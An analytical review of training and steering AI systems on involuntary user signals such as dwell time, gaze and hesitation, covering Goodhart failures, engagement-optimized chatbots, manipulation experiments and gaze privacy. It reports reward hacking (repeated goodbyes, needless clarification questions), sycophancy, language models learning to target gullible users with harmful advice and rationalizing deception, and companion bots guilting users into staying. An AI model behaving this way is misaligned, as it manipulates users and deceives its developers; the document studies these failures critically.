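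The value of a signal that is hard to fake depends on whether people have a reason to deceive. Buyers have one when they bargain, and sellers benefited from seeing the buyers' timing. People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have little to gain from misrepresenting which answer they prefer, so training on their involuntary reactions prevents little deception and takes away a means of correction. The case for such signals is stronger with paid annotators, because some may click through comparisons without reading. A developer can use timing or gaze to catch this without training a reward model on either.

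A system could also learn from both kinds of signal and let an explicit objection override the rest. For this to work, people would have to know that they can object and believe that objecting makes a difference. In the music experiment, participants who were told that the algorithm gave more weight to dwell time liked or disliked about a third fewer songs than those who were told nothing. A platform that tells its users it learns from dwell time may therefore receive fewer of the objections it needs.

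## What happens when a system is optimized on reactions users cannot control?

A system that learns from dwell time and receives few objections can't distinguish a video people kept watching because they enjoyed it from one they kept watching because it confused them. This does limited harm while a platform only uses dwell time to describe its audience. It does more harm once the platform searches thousands of items for the longest dwell times, because the search also finds the items where dwell time is most misleading.

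### Four ways a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law covers several different failures, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort into four types.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error, so it affects every imperfect proxy. Some videos have long dwell times because their viewers happened to have time to spare, so the videos at the top of the list are there partly because of quality and partly because of luck.

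In extremal failure, a relationship that holds for ordinary items does not hold for extreme ones. Someone who spends two minutes on a recipe probably likes it more than someone who spends ten seconds, but someone who spends twenty minutes may be unable to follow the instructions.

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy without changing what it previously measured. A recipe website that moves the ingredients to the bottom of the page will lengthen visits without improving the recipe. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, points out that this can't happen to someone who only selects from what already exists. Language models write new answers, so they are more exposed to this failure than a recommender with a fixed catalogue. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model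 may learn to score answers by length, and optimizing that score produces longer answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure requires a second party with goals of its own. The usual example is a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, some creators pad their videos because a platform rewards watch time.

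### Picking the best of a thousand

A small model shows how much damage optimization can do. Suppose an item's signal is the sum of two parts,

S = V + C

where V is the item's value to the user and C is capture, meaning whatever holds attention without being worth anything to the user, such as suspense, confusion or shock. Manheim and Garrabrant describe regressional failure with the same formula, using random noise in place of capture. Let both parts follow bell curves centred on zero, and measure everything in standard deviations of value. If capture varies σ times as much as value, and ρ is the correlation between them, the correlation between signal and value is

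r = (1 + ρσ) / √(1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

When a system picks the item with the strongest signal out of n items, that item's value averages r times the average highest of n draws from a standard bell curve. The highest draw averages 1.54 for 10 items, 3.24 for 1,000 and 4.86 for a million.

| Capture | Correlation of signal with value | Value of best of 10 | Value of best of 1,000 | Value of best of a million |
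|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varies as much as value, unrelated to it | 0.71 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Varies three times as much, unrelated | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Varies three times as much, correlation of −0.5 with value | −0.19 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.9 |

In the first row, the search works well, although half of the winner's signal comes from capture. In the second, the winner out of 1,000 items is still better than average, but capture contributes about nine times as much to its signal as value does. In the third, users would be better off with an item picked at random, and searching harder makes the result worse.

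The third case is at least easy to detect in advance, because a developer who asked people to rate a few hundred items would find a negative correlation between the signal and the ratings. A signal is more dangerous when the early data look good. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the extremes of the gap between the proxy and the goal. If very large gaps are common enough, optimization can go from helpful to useless, or even harmful.

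Suppose one item in 500 in the first row's example is shocking, with a value of −2 and a capture of +10. The correlation between signal and value falls only from 0.71 to 0.66, and more than half of all 300-item surveys would include no shocking item. But a set of 1,000 items contains at least one 86% of the time, and a shocking item always wins when present, so the average value of the winner falls to −1.4. A pilot test on a small catalogue would miss this, because picking the best of 10 still gives an average value of about 1.0.

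### Why control might matter

Involuntary signals are probably easier for a system to exploit than deliberate ones. Someone who dislikes a manipulative answer can withhold a thumbs-up, which removes the reward for manipulation. But they can't help slowing down at a confusing sentence, or looking at something alarming before they have judged it, so their disapproval never reaches the training data. A system rewarded for pauses or glances can therefore earn its reward by confusing or alarming users as easily as by interesting them.

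In the model, capture varies more without this veto. Capture may also become negatively correlated with value, because badly written text holds readers longer and is less useful to them.

This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and people do keep some control. In the gaze experiments they resisted most distractions, and anyone can close an app. But closing the app rejects the whole product, so the developer learns little about which answer went wrong. Deliberate signals are also flawed, because people willingly reward flattery, so the argument is mainly about which kind of failure to expect. Training on thumbs-ups favours whatever people approve of in the moment, while training on pauses favours whatever makes them stop, whether they approve or not.

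A direct test would let a system optimize people's pauses or glances over many rounds, then ask them whether they were glad to have seen the results. Some studies have done part of this. *GazeFusion* (2024) generates images designed to draw viewers' eyes to chosen places, and tests them by tracking the gaze of 20 people. Its aim is to control where people look rather than how long they stay. *MindPilot* (2026) describes a closed loop in which EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, guides an image generator.

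### Images optimized for neurons

The closest well-documented experiments optimized images for a reaction largely outside an animal's control, the firing of neurons in its visual cortex. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) recorded neurons in six macaque monkeys. An image generator turned lists of 4,096 numbers into pictures, starting with 40 random grey textures. The monkey saw each picture for a tenth of a second while the researchers counted how often the neuron fired. A genetic algorithm then kept the ten pictures that produced the most firing and made thirty new ones by mixing and slightly altering the lists of numbers. It repeated this for up to 250 generations, which took one to three hours.

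Firing rose significantly in 45 of 46 experiments. In 24 of them, the strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to any natural image in the comparison set, and it was significantly lower in only one. The evolved images did not look natural. For one neuron that responded well to photographs of monkeys, the process produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots.

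Bashivan and colleagues published a related experiment on three macaques in the same year. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* explains the method. Researchers train an artificial network to predict how real neurons respond to natural images, use it to design images that should excite those neurons most, and then show the images to the animal. This resembles training a chatbot with a reward model, because the optimizer works on a predicted reaction and the real reaction comes only later.

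Similar work on people mostly uses predicted responses. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports an optimized image that activated a model of the brain's face area about four times as strongly as a photograph of a face did. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images designed to excite models of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, and cites earlier work that targeted activity in the visual cortex of living people. *NeuroVolve* (2025) tailors images to models of individual people's brains.

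These experiments support the claim that an optimizer, using only the strength of a brain's reactions, can in an afternoon find images that provoke stronger reactions than most natural images do. They don't show that such images would hold anyone's attention. A neuron's firing is several steps away from a decision to keep watching, and the monkeys had to keep their eyes still, so they couldn't look away or linger. The researchers also had a much cleaner signal than a developer gets from one user's pauses, although a company with millions of users can average over their pauses.

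Rose, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, narrowed the first of these gaps. They evolved images in more than 250 experiments on two monkeys and found that these images resembled the parts of photographs the animals chose to look at. The features that excite these neurons therefore seem related to the ones that attract gaze, but the study didn't test whether the evolved images attracted gaze.

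Repetition may also weaken the effect. In Ponce and colleagues' experiments, responses to the unchanging comparison images tended to stay level or decline slightly as the neurons adapted. If people get used to shocking content in the same way, a system would have to keep finding new ways to shock them.

### Chatbots chosen for long conversations

Companies have already optimized chatbots on users' reactions, though mostly on reactions more deliberate than gaze. Chai runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes reward models trained for the app on several signals. The simplest counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message. Others used requests for a new reply and star ratings, which the app asked for on 5% of replies. Users choose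 to send a message, but they do it to continue the conversation rather than to judge the last reply.

The chatbot, which was not retrained, generated several replies to each message, four in the early tests, and showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest. Conversations became up to 70% longer, and over thirty days the number of new users who came back was more than 30% higher than without the reward model.

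This was a success by the paper's own standard, since Irvine and colleagues set out to make the chatbot engaging. They assumed that people talk longer when they find the replies captivating, and platforms made the same assumption about watch time. The higher retention suggests that many users were not put off, but it doesn't show that they were better off. A Goodhart failure would not show up in this data because both measures are forms of engagement.

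The simplest label also marks the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even if the user left satisfied, so a reward model trained on it will tend to give lower scores to polite goodbyes.

### Meta's heart reactions

Meta's chatbot developed the opposite habit, saying goodbye more often. People often give a heart to the message that closes a pleasant conversation, and Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. Giving a heart is also more deliberate than sending another message.

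The signal looked excellent before the team trained on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none directly optimized for hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from real users. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to be active a week or two later. The team then trained two versions with different weights on predicted hearts.

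| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking (exploiting the reward without doing what the developers wanted) only at the higher weight, where the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish. But more than half of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at the lower weight, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

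The goodbyes probably explain little of the gain in hearts. About 0.1% of messages received hearts, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. Those messages also contained about 2,100 more goodbyes. If each was twice as likely as an average message to earn a heart, the goodbyes account for only about two of the 28. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone that the team noticed throughout, and the largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Repeated goodbyes are easy to recognize as a trick, but it is much harder to tell how much a warmer tone benefits users and how much it merely captures them.

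Hearts rose when the reward model's scores rose, as its developers had asked. The failure came from the difference between hearts and helpfulness, and predicting hearts more accurately would not have fixed that.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports similar trouble with another chatbot in public use. Its developers predicted whether users would continue the conversation or press thumbs-up. Both predictions agreed well with a reward model trained on preferences, but the developers judged them unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and not when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, even if the question led to a good answer. Some kinds of conversation also got far more positive reactions than others, so a reward model could score well by recognizing the topic instead of the quality.

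### Cursor and the users who notice

Cursor's coding model learned to ask too many questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues report that it began to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. The number of edits would have kept falling steeply if the team had not changed the reward. The model had earlier exploited the reward by issuing invalid commands, which the team fixed more simply by counting those attempts as failures.

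Jackson and colleagues trust real users to notice such tricks, and they treat each trick as a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

That condition is hard to meet. The team noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, so users' reactions alone had not corrected the problem. The argument also holds only if users' objections affect the reward. A programmer annoyed by a broken edit can remove it or complain, and both lower the reward. If the reward were based on how long the programmer stared at the screen, the broken edit would raise it.

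As a model changes, old data records reactions to answers it no longer gives, and Jackson and colleagues say that training on such data would raise the risk of over-optimization. Cursor's frequent retraining on fresh data keeps the predicted reactions close to the real ones, but it can't help when the real reactions are a poor guide to what people want.

### Time spent and return visits at OpenAI

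OpenAI's experience with ChatGPT is further evidence that users' control over a signal doesn't make it safe to optimize. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o update that was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but people in a small live test liked it, so OpenAI went ahead. It began to withdraw the update three days after the release.

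For *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The article reports that the version OpenAI released had stood out in the live test partly because people were more likely to come back to it each day.

In August 2025, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success and said that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also said that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) listed among its principles: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

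Critics doubt that this protects users. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC offers a cynical reading of the principle, in which the company optimizes for retention and revenue instead. The DT Next opinion article *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit* repeats reports that OpenAI already optimizes for daily active users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an October 2025 internal memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

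A company can keep the promise about time and still pursue that goal, since someone who visits for two minutes every morning counts as a daily user. Return visits are probably a better measure than time spent, because opening an app is more deliberate than failing to close it, and a chatbot that wastes people's time should eventually lose them. But people also return out of habit or dependence, and the sycophantic update did well on this measure. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused this, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

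OpenAI's statements are about what it optimizes, and a company can optimize a measure without including it in the training reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers narrowed many versions of the April update to a handful before the live test. If the company uses return visits to help choose which of five versions to release, it is selecting for return visits. This selection pressure is much weaker than in training, but it adds up over many updates.

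### Limits on optimization

Developers can reduce over-optimization by not maximizing the signal. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends this for extremal failure and mentions quantilization, in which a system picks at random from the top fraction of options instead of taking the best one. In the example with one shocking item in 500, picking at random from the top tenth of 1,000 items gives an average value of about 1.2, compared with −1.4 for picking the item with the strongest signal. Without the shocking items, however, quantilization would lower the average value from 2.3 to 1.2. It also can't make a signal useful if the signal is negatively correlated with value, because then even mild optimization does harm.

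Han and colleagues limited optimization with the usual penalty for departing from the original model and by trying different weights on hearts. They also trained for helpfulness and safety, but used separate prompts for each goal. Only the heart model scored answers to the heart prompts, so a needless goodbye there was not penalized as unhelpful. For future work, they suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the same answer also scores high on helpfulness. This would allow a goodbye when the user is leaving but block one in the middle of a question.

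Several signals can be more informative than one. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts a range of user behaviours over different periods instead of a single reaction. If training raises one of these behaviours suspiciously, developers can identify it and turn it into a penalty. *CharacterFlywheel* still uses predicted thumbs-ups and continued conversations, but only as extra scores when ranking sample answers.

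Keeping the measure secret, which *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests for human adversaries, does little against a model in training. The model can learn by trial and error what raises its reward, as the genetic algorithm did with the monkeys' neurons.

### Checking against explicit judgements

A developer can use a second measure to find out how much of a strong signal is capture, provided that its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In the simplest version of the model, the best of 1,000 items has a signal of 4.6 and a value of 2.3. A second measure with unrelated errors would average 2.3 for that item, and the developer could tell from the drop that half of the original signal was not value. *NeuroVolve* uses this kind of check when it evolves images to excite one model of the brain and chooses the final image with another.

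OpenAI's live test was a poor check for flattery. It relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, but the update had also been trained on thumbs-up ratings, so flattery could raise both the reward and the test results. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the reward.

Developers can check a system trained on dwell time or gaze by later asking some users whether an answer was worth their time. They should keep these ratings out of training, because the ratings would no longer be an independent check if the system were optimized on them. A small survey may still miss rare but extreme items, so it should focus on the items with the strongest signals. In the example above, surveying the 20 items with the strongest signals out of 1,000 would cover every shocking item.

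### Weighting judgements instead of replacing them

Another safeguard is to rank answers by people's explicit choices and use the involuntary signal only to weight each choice. ResponseRank used response times this way, and Papadopoulos and colleagues suggested doing the same with gaze. A confusing answer may still make an annotator pause, but the pause only changes the weight of that comparison and can't turn a rejection into a preference.

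Over many comparisons, weighting choices by their speed can reverse the result. Suppose a shocking answer loses 70 of 100 comparisons. Annotators who choose it do so quickly, and those who reject it hesitate first. If fast choices have a weight of 1 and slow ones 0.3, its 30 wins count for 30 and its 70 losses for only 21, so training would favour the answer that most annotators rejected. With a minimum weight of 0.5, the losses would count for 35 and the majority would still win. A developer who weights choices by timing or gaze should therefore keep the range of weights narrow and check whether weighting has changed which answers win.

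## Can these signals be used to steer people's decisions?

A developer may weight choices by hesitation to learn what people prefer, but a seller could use the same signal to get them to choose something else. Suppose a shopping assistant detects that a customer keeps looking back at an expensive coat. The assistant could infer that the customer likes the coat and show similar ones. It could also change what the customer likes, for instance by showing expensive coats for weeks until cheaper ones look shabby. Or it could leave the customer's tastes alone, wait until the customer is close to giving in, and then offer a discount that ends in ten minutes.

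Most experiments on steering test whether a system can find the right moment or wording, because researchers can test that in an hour, while changing someone's tastes may take months.

### What counts as manipulation

Researchers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) call a chatbot's message manipulative if it plays on an emotion such as guilt, comes just after the user says they are leaving, and tries to override that decision by exploiting an emotional vulnerability. Their definition doesn't require the influence to be hidden. They also check whether people stay because they are enjoying themselves, in which case the word "manipulation" would fit less well.

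*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from the broader idea of influence. A system influences someone if their preferences develop differently from how they would have if the system had done nothing. Good teachers also influence people in this sense, so the definition leaves open which kinds of influence are legitimate.

The word "attempts" in the first definition suggests that someone must intend the effect. But De Freitas and colleagues classified messages by their wording alone, and they don't know whether the apps' designers were aware of those messages. Carroll and colleagues instead ask whether a system has an incentive to influence people, which it does if every optimal way of achieving its objective would change their preferences. A system can have this incentive even if nobody planned it. Intent matters for assigning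 blame, but incentives and effects are more useful for preventing harm, especially when a system has found a harmful tactic by trial and error.

### A question asked at the right moment

*Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether timing alone could change people's answers to moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and then saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". The computer had secretly picked one at random as the target. An eye tracker followed each participant's gaze, and the computer asked for a decision once the participant had looked at the target for at least 0.75 seconds and at the other answer for at least 0.25 seconds.

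Twenty people chose the target 58.2% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. In a repeat with 21 people, who could also answer before the prompt, the figure was 55.4%. Nobody reported noticing that the timing depended on their gaze. In drift-diffusion terms, the running total of evidence wanders back and forth, and the computer stopped it when it was probably leaning towards the target.

*Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface* gives the example of a woman who has decided to give up veal for moral reasons but is wavering between the veal and the chicken on a menu. The waiter happens to arrive while she is looking at the veal, and she orders it. If he had come a few seconds later, she might have ordered the chicken.

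These percentages leave out trials in which the participant didn't look at both answers for long enough within three seconds. Leaving them out can inflate the percentages, because someone who firmly prefers the other answer may hardly glance at the target. Suppose the timing has no effect and people choose the target in 50 trials out of 100. If 16 trials run out of time and people choose the target in only 5 of those, discarding them leaves 45 target choices out of 84, or 54%. When Pärnamets and colleagues counted every trial, the results were 53.8% and 53.3%, both still statistically significant.

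Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment in 2018. According to Falandays and Spivey (2020) in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, Newell and Le Pelley found an effect on some perceptual judgements, but the effect on moral judgements disappeared when they counted all the trials. They concluded that the original finding came from discarding trials.

Falandays and Spivey suspected that the new participants had firmer opinions on the same questions. They chose 36 moral questions on which people in a pilot survey had split between 40–60 and 60–40, and put them to 56 students. The students chose the target 62.7% of the time excluding the discarded trials and 52.3% including them. The second result was statistically significant in a simple test but not in a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and between questions. Spivey had worked on the original study, so this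 was not a fully independent replication.

The sceptics have since found an effect on choices about risk. In *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, Le Pelley and Newell (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 217 people, adjusting the offers until each person was indifferent between a sure reward and a gamble. When the timing of the prompt favoured the gamble, people valued a sure 100 points the same, on average, as a 50% chance of 266. When it favoured the safe option, the gamble had to offer 283. A typical participant offered a 50% chance of 275 points would therefore accept when the timing favoured the gamble and refuse when it favoured the safe option, but would accept a 50% chance of 350 either way.

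A well-timed question can therefore plausibly tip a close decision. For moral questions, the effect is probably at most about four percentage points and may be zero.

### A system that learned to push

The gaze experiments used a fixed rule, but Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a system to find its own ways of influencing people. They trained a neural network on records of people's choices until it could predict what someone would do next. They then used this network as a simulated person to train a second system, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what they wanted, and tested the second system on real people.

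In the first task, 157 people repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a smiley face worth one cent. The system had to make them prefer one square, the target, while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. It assigned the target's rewards to rounds when the person was likely to choose it. It also assigned many of the other square's rewards to those rounds, so that people rarely saw them. People chose the target 70% of the time.

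The second task required people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The system could change only the order of the shapes and had no information about the individuals it was testing. The 139 people who saw its sequence made 11.7 mistakes on average in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 for a random order.

In the third experiment, people received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any number of them with the system. The researchers tripled the investment, and the system decided how much to return. One version, trained to earn as much as possible, returned a lot in early rounds to build trust, then less and less, and nothing in the last round. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than a partner that acted at random. The same technique can serve a goal that many people would approve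 of.

In simulations of the squares task, a system trained against the model of human choices steered simulated people to its target choice 76% of the time. A system trained against a standard learning algorithm did so 58% of the time with the same simulated people.

Dezfouli and colleagues based their predictions only on past choices. Response times might improve the predictions, since they show how close someone is to switching, but the study did not test this. The system also had unusual control because it determined what people earned. People who chose the target were responding sensibly to the rewards they had seen, so the 70% result was due more to misleading evidence than to weak will.

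### Language models that single out receptive users

A language model can change its wording for each user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training rewards a model for thumbs-up ratings and some users, whom they call gameable, give those ratings to harmful answers. Other language models simulated the users. In each round, the model talked to these simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

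In one therapy-like setting, users described a temptation, such as going back to drugs, and gameable users approved of answers that encouraged it. When all users were gameable, a safety-trained model learned within a few rounds to give such answers. When only 2% were gameable, it learned to give them such answers while still giving the rest appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart using background notes, which included hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that targeting also emerged when the notes lacked these hints.

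Targeting earns the highest reward because the model can please both groups. It is also hard to notice. A developer who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of seeing none with the targeted users, and the trained models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The attempted remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data. In a travel-booking task where the booking tool failed, this stopped the model from telling users that the booking had succeeded, but the model learned to talk them out of the trip instead. For example, it questioned whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather.

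All of these results come from simulated users whose reactions the researchers designed to be exploitable. They show what training can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are. OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update is real-world evidence that a reward based on thumbs-up ratings can contribute to flattery, but not that the model singled out vulnerable people.

Williams and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before they answered. The reasoning often justified deceiving users by claiming it was for their own good. This looks like intent to deceive, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion. They suggest the models had learned to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

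### Chatbots that delay a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular companion apps by having GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye after four exchanges. They collected 200 replies per app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative. The rates of manipulative replies were 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31%. GPT-4o's goodbyes came from a prepared list, although the abstract calls them "real farewells".

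To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or with one of five replies modelled on those from the apps. In another experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
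|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |

The most effective reply, the promise of "one more thing", was also one of the least annoying. It made people curious without raising their intention to quit, so a company that watched for complaints might never see a reason to remove it. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. People who received it did not expect to enjoy continuing any more than those who got a neutral farewell.

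The replies changed people's minds less than the numbers imply. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so they may not have wanted to leave. The team examined 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In 75% of these, people said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they gave a polite reply, so many of the extra messages were part of saying goodbye. Asking what the "one more thing" is would also be normal politeness between people.

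The study does not show how the apps came to behave this way. De Freitas and colleagues list training, developers' instructions and unplanned side effects of training as possible causes. Some of the apps offer characters that users have created, and a character written as a jealous lover may cling without any training for engagement. Chai's developers have described rewarding replies that got another message from the user, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps. Its system may have changed since that account in 2023, but the result is a reason not to infer an app's training from its farewells.

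### Whose preferences count when a system can change them?

All these experiments were short. Over months, a system might also change what people want, making it unclear what serving them means. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to decide which request to follow, and the decision is harder if it spent the months in between soothing her worries about her health.

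Another of their examples shows how an ordinary objective can reward such influence. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but would like them if he saw enough. The first time the system shows him one, he rates it −100. That turns him into a believer, who rates each later one +100. Suppose he rates everything else 0. If R_t(a_t) is his rating at time t of what the system does then, a system that maximizes

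R₀(a₀) + R₁(a₁) + R₂(a₂) + …

earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him over three steps, and 800 over ten. Leaving him alone earns nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained to maximize engagement over time have essentially this objective, because each click or minute reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Judging everything by Bob's original preferences, R₀, would protect him here. But under the same rule, someone who starts out believing conspiracy theories would keep getting them even after changing their mind. The rule can also make people miserable. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into it and keep him there.

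Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The table shows how six of them would treat Bob.

| What the system maximizes or requires | Treatment of Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| His approval at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| His approval at the end | Converts him | Ignores everything he wanted earlier |
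| Approval by his original self | Leaves him alone | Can block welcome changes of mind |
| Approval by the person he would have become without the system | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him develop further |
| His immediate approval only | Leaves him alone | Ignores later harm, as with clickbait |
| Every possible version of him must prefer the result to inaction | Leaves him alone | Often rules out doing anything |

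Of the other two objectives, one forbids any change to how his preferences would naturally develop, and the other requires somebody to decide in advance which preferences are right. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

The problem also limits what a developer can learn by asking users afterwards whether an answer was worth their time, because Bob would say yes once the system had changed his preferences. Comparing users with a randomly chosen group who did not have the system could show that it had changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was good.

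### Steering outside the laboratory

No deployed system is publicly known to use live gaze or hesitation to time persuasion. Pärnamets and colleagues suggested that wearable eye trackers could one day be used to time interventions on shoppers. The closest common practice is the exit pop-up, an offer that a website shows when the visitor's pointer moves towards the button that closes the page. De Freitas and colleagues see a farewell to a chatbot as a similar opportunity. The pointer movement and the farewell are both fairly deliberate signs that someone is leaving.

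There are good reasons to doubt that gaze would add much. The measured effects are a few percentage points, in laboratories with accurate eye trackers, and they appear mainly when people are nearly undecided. Such people also lose little, by their own standards, if a well-timed question changes their choice. The effects may not last. The experiments recorded answers seconds after the prompt, and Pärnamets and colleagues did not repeat the moral questions later. A companion chatbot's most effective line kept people for less than 90 seconds longer, and it might work less well with repetition.

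Small effects can still be worth a lot to a seller. If a million customers are undecided about a purchase, a shift of three percentage points means 30,000 more sales, even if each customer barely cares. Customers lose more when the tempting option has drawbacks they aren't thinking about at that moment, as with a loan or a cigarette.

The larger effects in these studies came from controlling what people saw or read. Dezfouli's system arranged the rewards, and the language models chose the words. Hesitation could be more useful to such a system than to one that only chooses when to ask a question, because it would show which wording had brought a reluctant person closest to agreeing. None of these studies tested hesitation signals together with control over what people saw or read.

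## What do gaze and timing data give away, and what does the law protect?

A seller who tracks customers' eyes to judge how close they are to buying also collects information unrelated to the purchase. Eye movements differ between people with and without conditions such as autism, Parkinson's disease and schizophrenia, and between experts and beginners at chess or surgery. Researchers have also linked them to age, personality, drug use and mood. A log of response times contains far less of this information. Legal protection, however, depends mainly on whether the data can identify someone and what a company uses them for.

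### What gaze reveals besides preference

Eye movements can reveal sexual preference, body mass index, health and mental effort, according to research cited in *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios* (2025). Much of this depends on what the person is looking at. Glances at photographs of swimmers might show whom someone finds attractive, while the way they read a recipe is unlikely to. A platform that picks the photographs and records the response can therefore test for sexual preference without meaning to. It may not need an eye tracker, because the time people spend on each photograph in a feed gives a cruder version of the same information.

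Chatbot answers are mostly text, so gaze recorded during chats is more likely to expose how well someone reads. Long pauses on particular words can indicate that a reader is not a native speaker, and unusual reading patterns can be a sign of dyslexia. *From Gaze to Data* (2025) warns that feeding gaze into generative AI models raises serious privacy concerns because of inferences like these. Users can't check what their gaze reveals the way they can reread a typed question before sending it.

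Many of these findings come from laboratories, where researchers choose the images and control the lighting. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell what caused a reaction such as a widened pupil.

When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose a gaze test for an illness is right 90% of the time, both for people who have it and for people who don't, and 1% of a company's 10,000 users have it. The test flags 90 of the 100 people who are ill and 990 of the 9,900 who are not, so only about 8% of those flagged have the illness. The company would learn little about any one user, but could still treat all 1,080 people flagged as if they were ill.

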